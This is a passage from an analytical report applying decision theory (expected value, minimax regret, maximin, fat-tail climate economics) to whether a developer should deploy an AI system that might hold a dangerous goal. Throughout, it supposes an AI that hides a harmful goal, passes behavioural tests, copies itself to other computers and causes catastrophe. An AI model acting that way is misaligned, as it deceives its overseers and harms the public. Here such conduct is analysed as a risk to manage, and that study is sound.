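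If the losses C and D are finite but far larger than B, the minimax-regret fraction is close to D / (D + C). It is about 50% if the two disasters are equally bad and about 9.1% if K's is ten times worse. This answer may not be useful, because the developer would have to know the relative size of two catastrophes that nobody has seen.

A developer keen to deploy could exaggerate D, so the evidence for D should meet the same standard as the evidence for K. There should be good grounds to believe that the disaster is likely, that this system would prevent it, and that nothing else would in time. If a restricted version of the system could prevent the disaster, D would not count against refusing full deployment. For the grid agent, D is probably close to zero, since people already maintain grids without it. D could be large for a system that was the only hope of stopping a pandemic.

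### Rivals and the expiring option

Developers often say that if they do not deploy, someone else will. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines this argument with an option game, a model in which each competitor holds an option to invest that loses much of its value if the other invests first. In Tan's game, two countries or companies race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I, and wins a prize V if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both lose C.

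The loss in the running example is 1,000. If p is 20%, the prize is 100 and deployment costs 10, the leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. If the winner takes everything, the follower has no chance of the prize but bears the same risk, so it expects −200. Each player would rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if neither deployed.

The loss C appears in both payoffs, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever (1 − p)V exceeds I, which here means a prize above 12.5. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only for a prize above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", in which a player deploys even though it expects to lose. A larger C widens this region without deterring the players. If C were 10,000, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 2,512.5.

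The effect is stronger if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If one player puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, following has an expected value of −300, and the advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170. A larger C now makes that player more willing to deploy. If both players believe their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment if this developer holds back. Tan defends it by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players have not started racing and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan also assumes that more research time makes a system safer, but his comparison fixes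 the date of deployment, so it leaves out the safety gained if one player's restraint let the other do another year of research.

The first of Tan's two main remedies is to make the leader deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. A payment due only after a catastrophe would be useless, because there might be nobody left to collect it. The deposit would have to be 2C, twice the cost of global ruin, to make the leader take account of both players' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much, but argues that smaller deposits would still narrow the suicide region. The certificate would also need to require more than behavioural tests, because a system with a dangerous goal could pass them.

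Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that guarantees the follower part of the proceeds. In this example, the follower's share would have to be about 49% before the players waited as long as they should. Monitoring each other's progress would also help while both were far from success. But a player that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

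Rivalry also changes the value of waiting for a test. With p at 5%, deploying now was worth 55 to the developer and waiting was worth 95. Suppose that a rival may deploy its own system while the developer waits, that this system would have the same dangerous goal if K is true, and that deploying now would prevent the rival from deploying. If the rival does deploy, the developer loses the whole gain and still faces an expected loss of 50. Waiting is then better for the developer only if the chance that the rival deploys is below 28%. For society, the limit is 80%, because if the rival's system is safe, its users get the benefits instead. When a developer cites rivalry as a reason to deploy now, the loss it describes may therefore be mostly its own.

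### Objections to the expected-value case

Waiting only postpones most of the benefits of deployment. Tan describes the losses from delaying AGI as "recoverable and finite", which fits slower economic growth reasonably well but not the deaths of people in the meantime. Those deaths are the best argument for speed, but Bostrom's main model overstates how many would occur during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, whereas his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population per year. At that rate, even if only existing people count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If research lowered the risk by 10% a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk was about 6%, not the 19% that his formula gives.

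The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient chooses the operation and benefits if it succeeds, whereas a developer that deploys takes the risk on everyone's behalf. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and Jones likewise finds that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth. Both points hold only if these people would share in the gains. In Tan's model, the follower receives nothing from a successful launch and bears the full loss from a failed one. A developer that counted all of B but only a tenth of C would calculate a break-even probability of 50% instead of 9.1%.

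Finally, the estimate of p may be too weak to support the calculation. In Jones's first model with logarithmic utility, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, and he calls both values "completely made up". Some decisions are less sensitive to p. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether an AI company should take computing power for safety research from its customers or from its work on more capable models. In one scenario, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan describes these probabilities as judgments, but the condition that determines which source is preferable is the same for both starting probabilities.

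If p could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the decision to deploy is not so robust, because that range includes the 9.1% threshold. If not deploying would cause a loss D of 1,000 under G, the threshold is 52% and the whole range favours deployment. But this result depends on D, which may be as hard to estimate as p.

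## When minimax regret turns into non-deployment

A developer who can't estimate p can still use minimax regret, but has to know how the loss under K grows with the fraction deployed. The 9.1% hedge was calculated by assuming that the loss is proportional to that fraction. Other patterns are at least as plausible for AI, and under some of them minimax regret leads to the same choice as maximin, which is not to deploy.

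The largest regret from not deploying is B, and any deployment has a regret under G smaller than B. Minimax regret therefore recommends not deploying only if every available deployment, however small, would lose at least B under K. In the running example, the smallest possible release would have to be able to do as much harm as the full release could do good.

### Five ways the harm could grow

The table gives the minimax-regret choice for four patterns of harm with a finite loss. In a fifth pattern, any deployment causes an unlimited loss. The patterns and figures are illustrations based on the running example, not results from the literature. In every pattern, the gain under G is proportional to the level of deployment.

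| Harm if K is true | Best choice if C = 1,000 | Largest regret | Best choice if C = 100,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the fraction deployed | 9.1% | 90.9 | 0.1% | 99.9 |
| Full loss from any deployment | none | 100 | none | 100 |
| Full loss, but only above 20% | 20% | 80 | 20% | 80 |
| 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of causing the full loss | 10 copies | 99 | none | 100 |

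**Proportional harm.** The best fraction, B / (B + C), shrinks as C grows but is above zero for every finite C. By Manski's general formula, the largest regret at that fraction is BC / (B + C). Hedging therefore improves on not deploying by

B − BC / (B + C) = B² / (B + C),

which is 9.1 when C is 1,000 and about 0.1 when C is 100,000. An advantage of 0.1 would hardly pay for the meeting to discuss it. If a partial release had a fixed cost of 1, not deploying would be better once C was above 9,900.

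Deployments also come in whole units. If full deployment means 1,000 copies, deploying a single copy loses C / 1,000 under K, which is more than 100 once C is above 100,000. Beyond that point, the number of copies that minimizes maximum regret is zero, although the corresponding fraction reaches zero only in the limit.

**Full loss from any deployment.** This pattern fits the grid agent if a single copy could cause the blackout. It would also fit a system that could copy itself from its first user's computer to many others. Deploying to 1% of users then loses 1,000 under K, the same as deploying to everyone.

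Manski's argument for a fractional allocation relied on regret under K rising gradually from zero until it equalled the falling regret under G. Here, regret under K jumps from 0 to 1,000 with the first user, so the two are never equal. Full deployment dominates partial deployment because it loses no more under K and gains more under G. Minimax regret therefore selects no deployment if C is greater than B and full deployment if C is smaller. A loss of 101 is enough to rule out deployment. Manski allows for an exception of this kind when he writes that the minimax-regret allocation is always fractional "absent large fixed costs". The catastrophe acts as such a cost, incurred only if K is true.

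**Harm above a known threshold.** Suppose that human operators can take over from the grid agent as long as it runs no more than 20% of the grid. A dangerous agent produces no gain or loss up to that point, and causes the full loss beyond it. Deploying to exactly 20% has a regret of 80 under G and none under K, while going any further risks a regret of 1,000. The minimax-regret choice is therefore 20%, and it would still be 20% if C were 100,000 or unlimited. If the harm instead rose steadily from zero at 20% to 1,000 at full deployment, the choice would be 25.9%.

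The threshold is hard to know. If it could be anywhere between 5% and 20%, a deployment above 5% might cause the full loss, so the best choice falls to 5%. If the developer cannot rule out a threshold of zero, the best choice is not to deploy.

Suppose full deployment means 1,000 copies, and under K each copy has an independent 1% chance of finding an opportunity to cause the full loss, C. The expected loss from n copies is then C(1 − 0.99ⁿ). When C is 1,000, ten copies have an expected loss of 95.6 under K and a regret of 99 under G. An eleventh copy would raise the expected loss to 104.7, so ten copies minimize the maximum regret.

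The formula for proportional harm would have given 91 copies, which would have a 60% chance of causing the catastrophe if K were true. The danger grows fastest at the start, since the first copy brings only 0.1% of the gain but a 1% chance of the catastrophe if K is true. When C is 100,000, that copy alone has an expected loss of 1,000 under K, ten times the gain from full deployment, so the developer should not deploy any. This calculation doesn't need p, but it does need the probability that each copy would cause the catastrophe if K were true. If that probability might be more than 10%, the developer should deploy none even when C is only 1,000.

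If any deployment would cause an unlimited loss under K, then every deployment has unlimited regret under K. Not deploying has a regret of 100, so minimax regret recommends not deploying. This assumes that not deploying cannot also cause an unlimited loss, and it leaves open whether any loss should count as unlimited.

A developer who doesn't know which pattern applies can treat each one as a different version of K and compare options by their largest regret across all versions. If even the smallest deployment causes the full loss in one version, every deployment has a largest regret of at least 1,000, and minimax regret favors holding back. The rule is therefore almost as sensitive as maximin to which hypotheses the developer admits. Someone who wants to defend a fractional deployment needs evidence that a small release would do only a little harm, and it isn't enough that this seems likely.

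### Why fewer copies do not diversify across goals

The comparison with investment can make a fractional deployment seem safer than it is. Splitting the x-pox patients between two drugs guarantees that half survive. Deploying 100 copies of a model instead of 1,000 gives no such guarantee, because the copies run on the same weights, and if K is true of one, it is true of all. It is like buying ten shares in a company instead of a hundred, which reduces the investor's stake without diversifying the portfolio.

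In the last example, each copy had an independent 1% chance of finding an opportunity to cause the loss. What the copies would do with an opportunity was not independent, because under K every copy that found one would take it.

Deploying an AI system to fewer users is enough of a hedge if harm is proportional to the number of users, but it does not help if a single copy can do all the harm.

A developer could diversify across goals by deploying several different models. Suppose it deploys ten, each serving a tenth of the users and each with an independent 5% chance of having a dangerous goal. If harm is proportional to the number of users a dangerous model serves, the expected loss is 50, the same as from giving one such model to everyone, but losing the full 1,000 is extremely unlikely because all ten would have to be dangerous. If a single dangerous model can cause the full loss, using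 ten makes matters worse, raising the chance of catastrophe from 5% to about 40%. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, since models trained on similar data by similar methods may well go wrong in the same way.

### When a fraction differs from a lottery

A developer that won't deploy to a fraction of users could still use a lottery to decide whether to deploy to everyone. Economists often use the same mathematics for fractional deployment and a lottery. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, point out that this requires welfare to be linear in the share treated, with no spillovers from one person's treatment to others. A blackout is a very large spillover. If one copy of the grid agent can cause it, then under K, deploying to 9.1% of users brings the full loss for certain, while a 9.1% chance of full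 deployment brings it only 9.1% of the time.

The lottery never leads to a partial deployment, so its expected regret is still 90.9 under either hypothesis, as it was when harm was proportional. Refusing has a regret of 100, so the lottery is the better choice under minimax regret even where any partial deployment would be pointless. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows the best lottery for each pattern when C is 1,000.

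| Harm if K is true | Best choice without a lottery | Largest regret | Best choice with a lottery | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9.1% | 90.9 | no improvement | 90.9 |
| Full loss from any deployment | none | 100 | 9.1% chance of full deployment | 90.9 |
| Full loss only above 20% | 20% | 80 | 7.4% chance of full deployment, otherwise 20% | 74.1 |
| 1% chance per copy | 10 copies | 99 | 9.1% chance of full deployment | 90.9 |

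If the developer allows lotteries, minimax regret never leads to a flat refusal while the loss C is finite. When C is 100,000, the rule still gives full deployment a 0.1% chance. If C is unlimited, the rule leads to refusal, because any chance of an unlimited loss makes expected regret unlimited.

### Whether to accept the lottery

Two arguments support the lottery, odd as it is. Manski observes that any rule based on sample data makes a random choice from the point of view of someone who has not yet seen the data. A developer that deploys if its system passes at least 95 of 100 tests already lets chance affect its decision, so it can hardly object to a lottery just for being random. If the results are equally likely under G and K, its rule is equivalent to a lottery. Drawing lots over the whole deployment also treats all users alike after the draw, which avoids the fairness objection to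 dividing them that Montiel Olea and colleagues also mention.

However, the lottery's regret of 90.9 is an average. If K is true, the developer's actual regret will be either 0 or 1,000. An average is a good guide for someone who will make many similar decisions and can absorb an occasional bad result, but after an unrecoverable loss the developer may have no further decisions to make.

A developer can give large regrets more weight before averaging. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* proposes this for treatment decisions, for example by averaging squared regret. In the running example, squaring cuts the recommended probability of full deployment from 9.1% to about 1%. If harm were proportional to the fraction deployed, squaring would leave the recommended fraction at 9.1%, because a fraction's regret is certain under each hypothesis, and two equal regrets remain equal when squared.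 With logarithmic welfare and a world initially worth 1,000, the developer would reject every lottery, since each has some chance of destroying everything.

The lottery is also hard to carry out honestly. If the draw favoured deployment and the developer applied minimax regret again, the rule would require another draw instead of deployment. A developer keen to deploy could lose a draw and try again the following month. After ten draws at 9.1%, the chance of having deployed is 61%. If ten developers with equally doubtful systems each draw once, the chance that at least one deploys is also 61%, even though each could say it had followed the rule.

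I think these objections outweigh a reduction in largest regret from 100 to 90.9 when nobody can recover from the loss. But a developer that excludes lotteries is adding a restriction that isn't part of minimax regret. When harm is all-or-nothing and C is finite, minimax regret recommends refusal only because of that restriction.

### What still separates minimax regret from maximin

If one copy could cause the full loss and the developer has excluded lotteries, minimax regret and maximin both recommend not deploying, but different things would change each rule's recommendation.

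If B, the gain from full deployment, rose above 1,000, minimax regret would switch to full deployment, while maximin would still reject it. A safer design could also change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose the developer could build a restricted version that gained 20 under G and lost 50 under K. Its largest regret would be 80, compared with 100 for not deploying, so minimax regret would prefer it. Maximin would reject it because it could lose something. A developer who uses minimax regret could therefore deploy a useful version if its possible loss were below 100, whereas one who uses maximin would have to reduce the possible loss to zero.

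When harm begins only above 20%, the worst outcome is 0 at every deployment level up to 20%, so maximin ranks them equally, while minimax regret selects 20%. Maximin sometimes leads to a mixture. In an example Manski gives, each of two actions yields 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the maximin choice is to split evenly between them. In the running example, however, not deploying always yields 0, so splitting only makes the worst outcome worse.

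The rules also respond differently to evidence. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policy maker who has noisy data about a new policy and could not be sure whether it was better than the status quo even with unlimited data. They show that in this setting no way of using the data is dominated by another, not even adopting the policy when the results look bad. The policy maker therefore needs a criterion beyond dominance to choose among them.

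Maximin is little help, because it keeps the status quo whatever the data show. The theorem assumes that the status quo can do as badly in states where keeping it is right as in any other state. The running example meets this condition, since not deploying is worth 0 under both hypotheses.

Minimax regret uses the data, but it may not give a single answer. If the range of effects that the data leave open is wide enough compared with the sampling error, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and all of them sometimes randomise. The proof covers rules under which better results never lead to less treatment. A rule that doesn't randomise could do about as well by using some irrelevant detail of the data in place of a random draw, but Montiel Olea and colleagues consider such rules unnatural.

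The paper's main example is a country that has to predict a policy's effect from estimates in other countries. Randomising becomes necessary when the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate. In the paper's illustrative figures, these two effects can differ by up to 18.75. Suppose the estimate from the most similar country is −20, so that even the most favourable extrapolation is negative. The formulas then imply that one optimal rule gives the policy to nobody and another gives it to about 8% of people. Both rules have the same maximum regret, but if the policy were to deploy a dangerous AI system, the second could cause a catastrophe that the first would avoid.

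To choose among them, Montiel Olea and colleagues propose the rule that randomises least often. In their example, it divides the population only if the estimated range of effects includes both benefit and harm. Their theorem about minimax regret does not apply directly to the running example, because it assumes that every possible effect has an equally large opposite, whereas C is ten times B. But a similar ambiguity arises if harm is proportional and test scores carry no information about K. Deploying to 18.2% of the population after an even score and to nobody after an odd one then has the same expected regret as always deploying to 9.1%.

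Minimax regret and maximin differ more clearly when the developer has a good but imperfect test. Suppose a benign system always passes and a dangerous one passes 1% of the time. One copy of a dangerous system could still cause the full loss. Deploying fully after a pass has no regret under G and an expected regret of 10 under K, while never deploying has a maximum regret of 100. Minimax regret therefore favours deploying after a pass. Maximin still rules out deployment, because an expected loss of 10 under K is worse than 0, and it would do so even if only one dangerous system in a million passed.

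More generally, minimax regret supports full deployment after a pass if dangerous systems pass less often than B / C, which is 10% of the time when C is 1,000 and 0.1% when C is 100,000. This calculation averages over chance outcomes, as the lottery did, so someone who rejects such averages for unrecoverable losses would want a test that dangerous systems pass even less often. But the test has a justification that the lottery lacks, because it makes deployment much more likely when G is true than when it is false.

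### A theorem about policies that always succeed

Minimax regret has had some success in training AI agents. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in environments, such as mazes, that an adversary designed. They rewarded the adversary for increasing the agent's regret, which they estimated by comparing the agent's score with that of a second agent in the same maze. Regret is zero in an impossible maze because no agent can do well there, so this reward favours mazes that are hard but solvable, whereas rewarding the adversary only for the agent's failure would lead it to build mazes with no way through.

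They also prove a theorem that sounds promising for the developer. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimax regret will then choose a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. This is because such a policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret at least as large as the gap.

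Maximin offers no such guarantee. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin chooses the policy that scores 0 because it avoids the −1, while minimax regret chooses the other.

If the theorem applied to deployment, a developer using minimax regret would release every benign system and withhold every dangerous one. But the theorem requires a policy that succeeds in both cases, by deploying if G is true and holding back if K is true. The developer has no such policy, because the test results are the same in both cases and the developer therefore has to act the same way. A decisive test would change this, because the developer could wait for the result and follow it.

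The theorem does apply if success means only avoiding a catastrophe. Not deploying then succeeds under both hypotheses. If any deployment causes the full loss under K, every payoff is either between 0 and 100 or exactly −1,000, and the condition about the gap becomes C > B. By the theorem, minimax regret then avoids the catastrophe, as in the earlier calculation. The theorem no longer applies if harm is proportional or the developer allows lotteries, because payoffs can then fall between the two groups. Those are also the cases in which minimax regret accepts some exposure to K.

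In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the same approach to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse trained for a high average score may learn to go to the corner, because the exceptions are too rare to matter much. An adversary that maximises regret would keep moving the cheese until the mouse learned to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum performs almost as well as possible however the mix of situations changes after training. In their experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than the standard one but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

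The proof assumes that developers can train the agent, and reward it correctly, in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. A developer whose tests have not ruled out K may have no access to such situations. The main result also assumes that the agent can tell which situation it is in. In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop that assumption and find that some regret may be unavoidable, because no single policy is best in two situations that look the same but require different actions. The developer has this problem with G and K, and if harm is proportional, its unavoidable regret is 90.9. Training of this kind might therefore make K less likely, but it does not settle what a developer should do with a system for which K is still possible.

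When some regret is unavoidable, minimax regret can also fail to separate good options from worse ones. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) reports that once an agent's largest regret can fall no further, the adversary offers only situations in which the agent cannot improve. Learning then stops, even though the agent could still do better in other situations. A developer that refuses to deploy has a similar problem, because its largest regret is 100, from the chance that G is true. Suppose that leaving the system's weights poorly secured would lose 50 if K is true, and that securing them would lose nothing. The largest regret is 100 either way, so minimax regret ranks the two options equally, although securing the weights is plainly better. The paper's refinement keeps the minimax-regret guarantee and then looks for the best performance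 in the remaining situations. The developer only needs to discard dominated options before applying minimax regret.

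## Unlimited losses and the fat-tail argument in climate economics

If K's loss is unlimited, minimax regret and expected value both rule out any deployment that risks it, no matter how large its finite benefit. The main debate about whether such losses exist comes from climate economics, where Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" seemed to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could fail.

The theorem depends on a fat-tailed probability distribution, in which the probability of more extreme outcomes falls so slowly that they can dominate the expected value. Hurricane damage in the United States is an example. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) reports that the best-fitting normal distribution, or bell curve, puts only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion in damage. Three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 exceeded that. With a fat tail, the next record event may also be far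 worse than the worst so far.

### How limited data produce a fat tail

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging 22 studies, he estimated about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. Warming would also release greenhouse gases from thawing soils. Allowing for this raised the 5% and 1% thresholds to about 11.5°C and 22.6°C, which he rounded to 10°C and 20°C. He called the results "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but argued that their crudeness made the problem more serious.

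His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Consumption per person, after subtracting climate damage, is 1 today and c in the future, with

ln c = μ + sZ.

Here μ is the average, Z is a random shock of known shape, and s measures how widely outcomes spread around the average. Nobody knows s, so people estimate it from n past observations and a prior belief that gives large values of s less weight, in proportion to 1/sᵏ.

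If Z is normal and people know s, outcomes far from the average are extremely unlikely. But people who have to estimate s must average over all the values consistent with the data, including a few large ones, and the result is a Student-t distribution. Its density falls only as a power of the distance from the average, with exponent n + k. With ten degrees of freedom (roughly ten observations), the chance of an outcome more than five times the estimated spread below the average is about 1 in 3,700, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million for a normal distribution with a known spread.

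Weitzman also assumes that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He uses the same kind of utility function as Jones, with curvature γ, so an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c^γ. If γ is 2, people with a hundredth of today's consumption value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do today. The amount people would give up now for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is

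β × E[1/c^γ] = β × E[e^(−γ ln c)],

where β discounts the future. As ln c falls, the probability shrinks as a power of its size, but the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expected value is infinite for any finite amount of data and any β above zero. Weitzman concludes that uncertainty of this kind may matter more than the discount rate, which economists had been arguing about for years.

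The exponential may outpace the falling density only when consumption is extremely low. If the density falls as the tenth power and γ is 2, the density multiplied by the value of an extra unit shrinks until consumption is down to about 0.7% of today's level, and then grows. The infinity comes entirely from consumption levels at which everyone would have starved.

### When the expected loss converges

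The expected loss from a fat-tailed distribution can be finite or infinite. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is (100/x)ᵃ for any x above 100. A smaller a then means a fatter tail. The table shows the expected loss when losses above a cap are counted as equal to the cap.

| Exponent (a) | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 1,021 | 2,403 | unlimited |
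| 0.5 | 19,900 | about 20 million | unlimited |

The expected loss converges when a is greater than 1. The cap hardly matters when a is 2, but when a is 0.5 the answer depends almost entirely on which cap the analyst chooses.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, derives similar conditions for consumption. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a very low level c is proportional to cᵃ, so its density is proportional to cᵃ⁻¹, and the value of an extra unit is 1/c^γ. The expected value of an extra unit is the integral of their product, which is finite near zero only if γ is less than a. Expected utility is finite under the weaker condition that γ is less than a + 1. With a = 3 and γ = 2, both are finite. With a = 2 and γ = 2.5, expected utility is finite but the expected value of an extra unit is not, and with γ = 3.5 both are infinite.

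Weitzman's result is stronger because he assumes a power-law tail for the logarithm of consumption, not for consumption itself. The chance that consumption falls below c then shrinks more slowly than any power of c as c approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that this is an important further assumption.

### The cap and the value of a life

Weitzman assumes that consumption cannot fall below a minimum, D, at which people die, and sets D according to how much people would pay to avoid death. He does not claim that people would pay an infinite price.

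Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Weitzman puts it at about 100 times a person's annual consumption. He writes λ for the corresponding value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, which he presumes is much larger. When γ is 2, his formula gives D = 1 / (1 + λ).

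The theorem states that, with the cap in place, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows, for any given n and k. But if λ is fixed, enough data will bring the price to its true value. Whether the tail matters therefore depends on how much people know relative to how much they could lose.

In one of Weitzman's examples, where λ is 1,000, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. The table extends this example to other values of λ. Its last column applies the same utility function to AI deployment and gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking for a system that would otherwise make consumption unlimited.

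| λ | Minimum consumption | Payment to avoid a 0.5% risk | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% of consumption | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 0.01% |

Every figure in the table is finite, but the acceptable risk falls tenfold each time λ rises tenfold, and nobody knows λ to within a factor of ten. Weitzman gives a similar answer to people who object to the infinity. They can remove it by limiting the loss or cutting off the tail, but the result then depends on where they put the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to their particular formal statement.

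### Objections to the theorem

Nordhaus mainly objects that the theorem requires special conditions, and *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) gives a version of his argument. One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero. A society with such a utility function would pay $10 trillion for a defence against an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

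The asteroid example is a good reason to reject unlimited losses, but Weitzman already rules them out with his cap. The example is less helpful for judging how large the finite loss is, which the cap leaves open.

Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. Ice cores show how temperature and carbon dioxide have moved together over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this relationship overstates climate sensitivity, so Nordhaus uses it to set an upper limit on sensitivity of about 12°C. Weitzman had already argued that limiting the temperature would not limit the harm, since nobody knows what such warming would do to people. Economists usually estimate that harm by extending a formula fitted to mild warming. Two of the formulas Weitzman discusses can both give consumption of about 97% of its level without warming at 3°C, but 45% and 30% at 20°C.

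Nordhaus then examines the size of past economic collapses, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimates a tail exponent of about 4.2 for all large declines and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative value, he concludes that the theorem would need a γ of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But his exponent appears to describe the chance of falling below a given level, in which case the conditions given earlier put the threshold for γ at 3. For the worst collapses, the threshold is 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which is uncomfortably close to Weitzman's γ of 2. These countries could also trade with the rest of the world and receive help from it, which would not be possible after a global catastrophe.

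Direct evidence about climate sensitivity does not settle the matter either. Conte and Kelly know of no study that has tested whether the tails of the estimated distributions decline as a power law or exponentially, although Weitzman thinks the distinction matters for policy. They find nothing in the empirical literature that contradicts his description of the tail.

Nordhaus makes a different objection, which is harder to answer. He argues that the theorem shows the future may be terrible but does not compare policies. If no available policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, for example, those impacts would not affect the choice of policy, however bad they were. For the AI developer, only the losses that deployment would add should count against deploying.

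The economists John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected that an infinite price for one more unit does not imply an infinite total payment. Suppose people consume 1 today and will consume 1 in the future with a 99% chance or nothing with a 1% chance. With γ at 2, the first small amount of guaranteed future consumption is worth an infinite amount. But once people have saved something, their future consumption can't fall to zero, so the value of further saving is finite. If they don't discount the future, they save about 13% of today's consumption. Weitzman used the price of a guaranteed unit to indicate how much uncertainty costs. Treating that price as a budget for preventing catastrophe would greatly overstate what people should spend.

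Robert Pindyck questioned the attention to fat tails because a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if it makes serious losses common enough. If γ = 2 and λ = 100, halving consumption reduces utility by 1 unit and extinction reduces it by 100. A 10% chance of halving consumption, and no chance of anything worse, has an expected loss of 0.1. A 1% chance of halving it, plus a 0.01% chance of extinction, has an expected loss of 0.02. A developer that looked only for extreme outcomes could miss a larger expected loss from ordinary accidents.

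Other critics concentrate on the utility function. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues derive the conditions a utility function must satisfy to keep the results of a cost-benefit analysis from depending on this kind of assumption about the tail. The function 1 − e^(−c), for instance, never falls below zero, so its expected value is always finite. But it makes an extra unit of consumption worth only 2.7 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average, which seems far too low. Antony Millner also treated the choice of welfare function as central. Bounded utility removes the infinity, but people still have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, and they can't derive that from mathematics.

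### How quickly the tail thins

Although Weitzman's theorem holds for any finite amount of data, the tail of the Student-t distribution thins quickly as the first data arrive. The table gives the chance that an outcome falls below the average by more than five times the estimated spread.

| Degrees of freedom | Chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 130 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 30 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Spread known exactly | 1 in 3.5 million |

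In this model, people can learn that a catastrophe is unlikely without seeing one, because the same quantity, s, controls both everyday variation and extreme outcomes. If s were large, past observations would have been widely scattered, so a run of observations close to the average is evidence that s is small. If the loss is capped, this evidence can be enough to make the tail unimportant.

Learning about the climate is slower than it appears in the table, because some feedbacks take centuries and the modern temperature record is much shorter. Even so, Conte and Kelly report significant progress in narrowing the upper tail. Weitzman worries that we may learn too late, since today's emissions commit the planet to warming for centuries.

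An AI developer has a worse problem, because K fits the results of ordinary tests as well as G does. Unlike in the climate model, nothing connects everyday observations to the catastrophe. Good behaviour in the tests would be evidence against K if a system with a dangerous goal also tended to make more small mistakes.

### Whether the argument carries over to a dangerous goal

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes, along with pandemics and asteroids. He thought that each might deserve its own analysis, which should depend on how much people have observed and how strong their prior reasons are for thinking the danger small. For asteroids, people have observed orbits and past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he argued that countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, so a new one is unlikely to take over. A new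 kind of AI system has no comparable record, and natural selection has not tested its goals, so on this reasoning AI resembles climate change more than asteroids.

However, the theorem does not apply directly to the choice between G and K. It requires a range of possible severities with no upper limit, whereas the running example has only one catastrophic outcome, with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is pC, which is finite unless C itself is unlimited, and neither case involves a fat tail.

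Uncertainty about the probability of K also works differently from uncertainty about s. A developer who thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 9% has an expected loss of 50 from full deployment, the same as one who is sure that p is 5%. Averaging over values of s, by contrast, makes extreme outcomes much more likely than they would be at a typical value of s. A developer who dislikes not knowing p may still prefer a more cautious rule, but the dismal theorem does not justify that preference.

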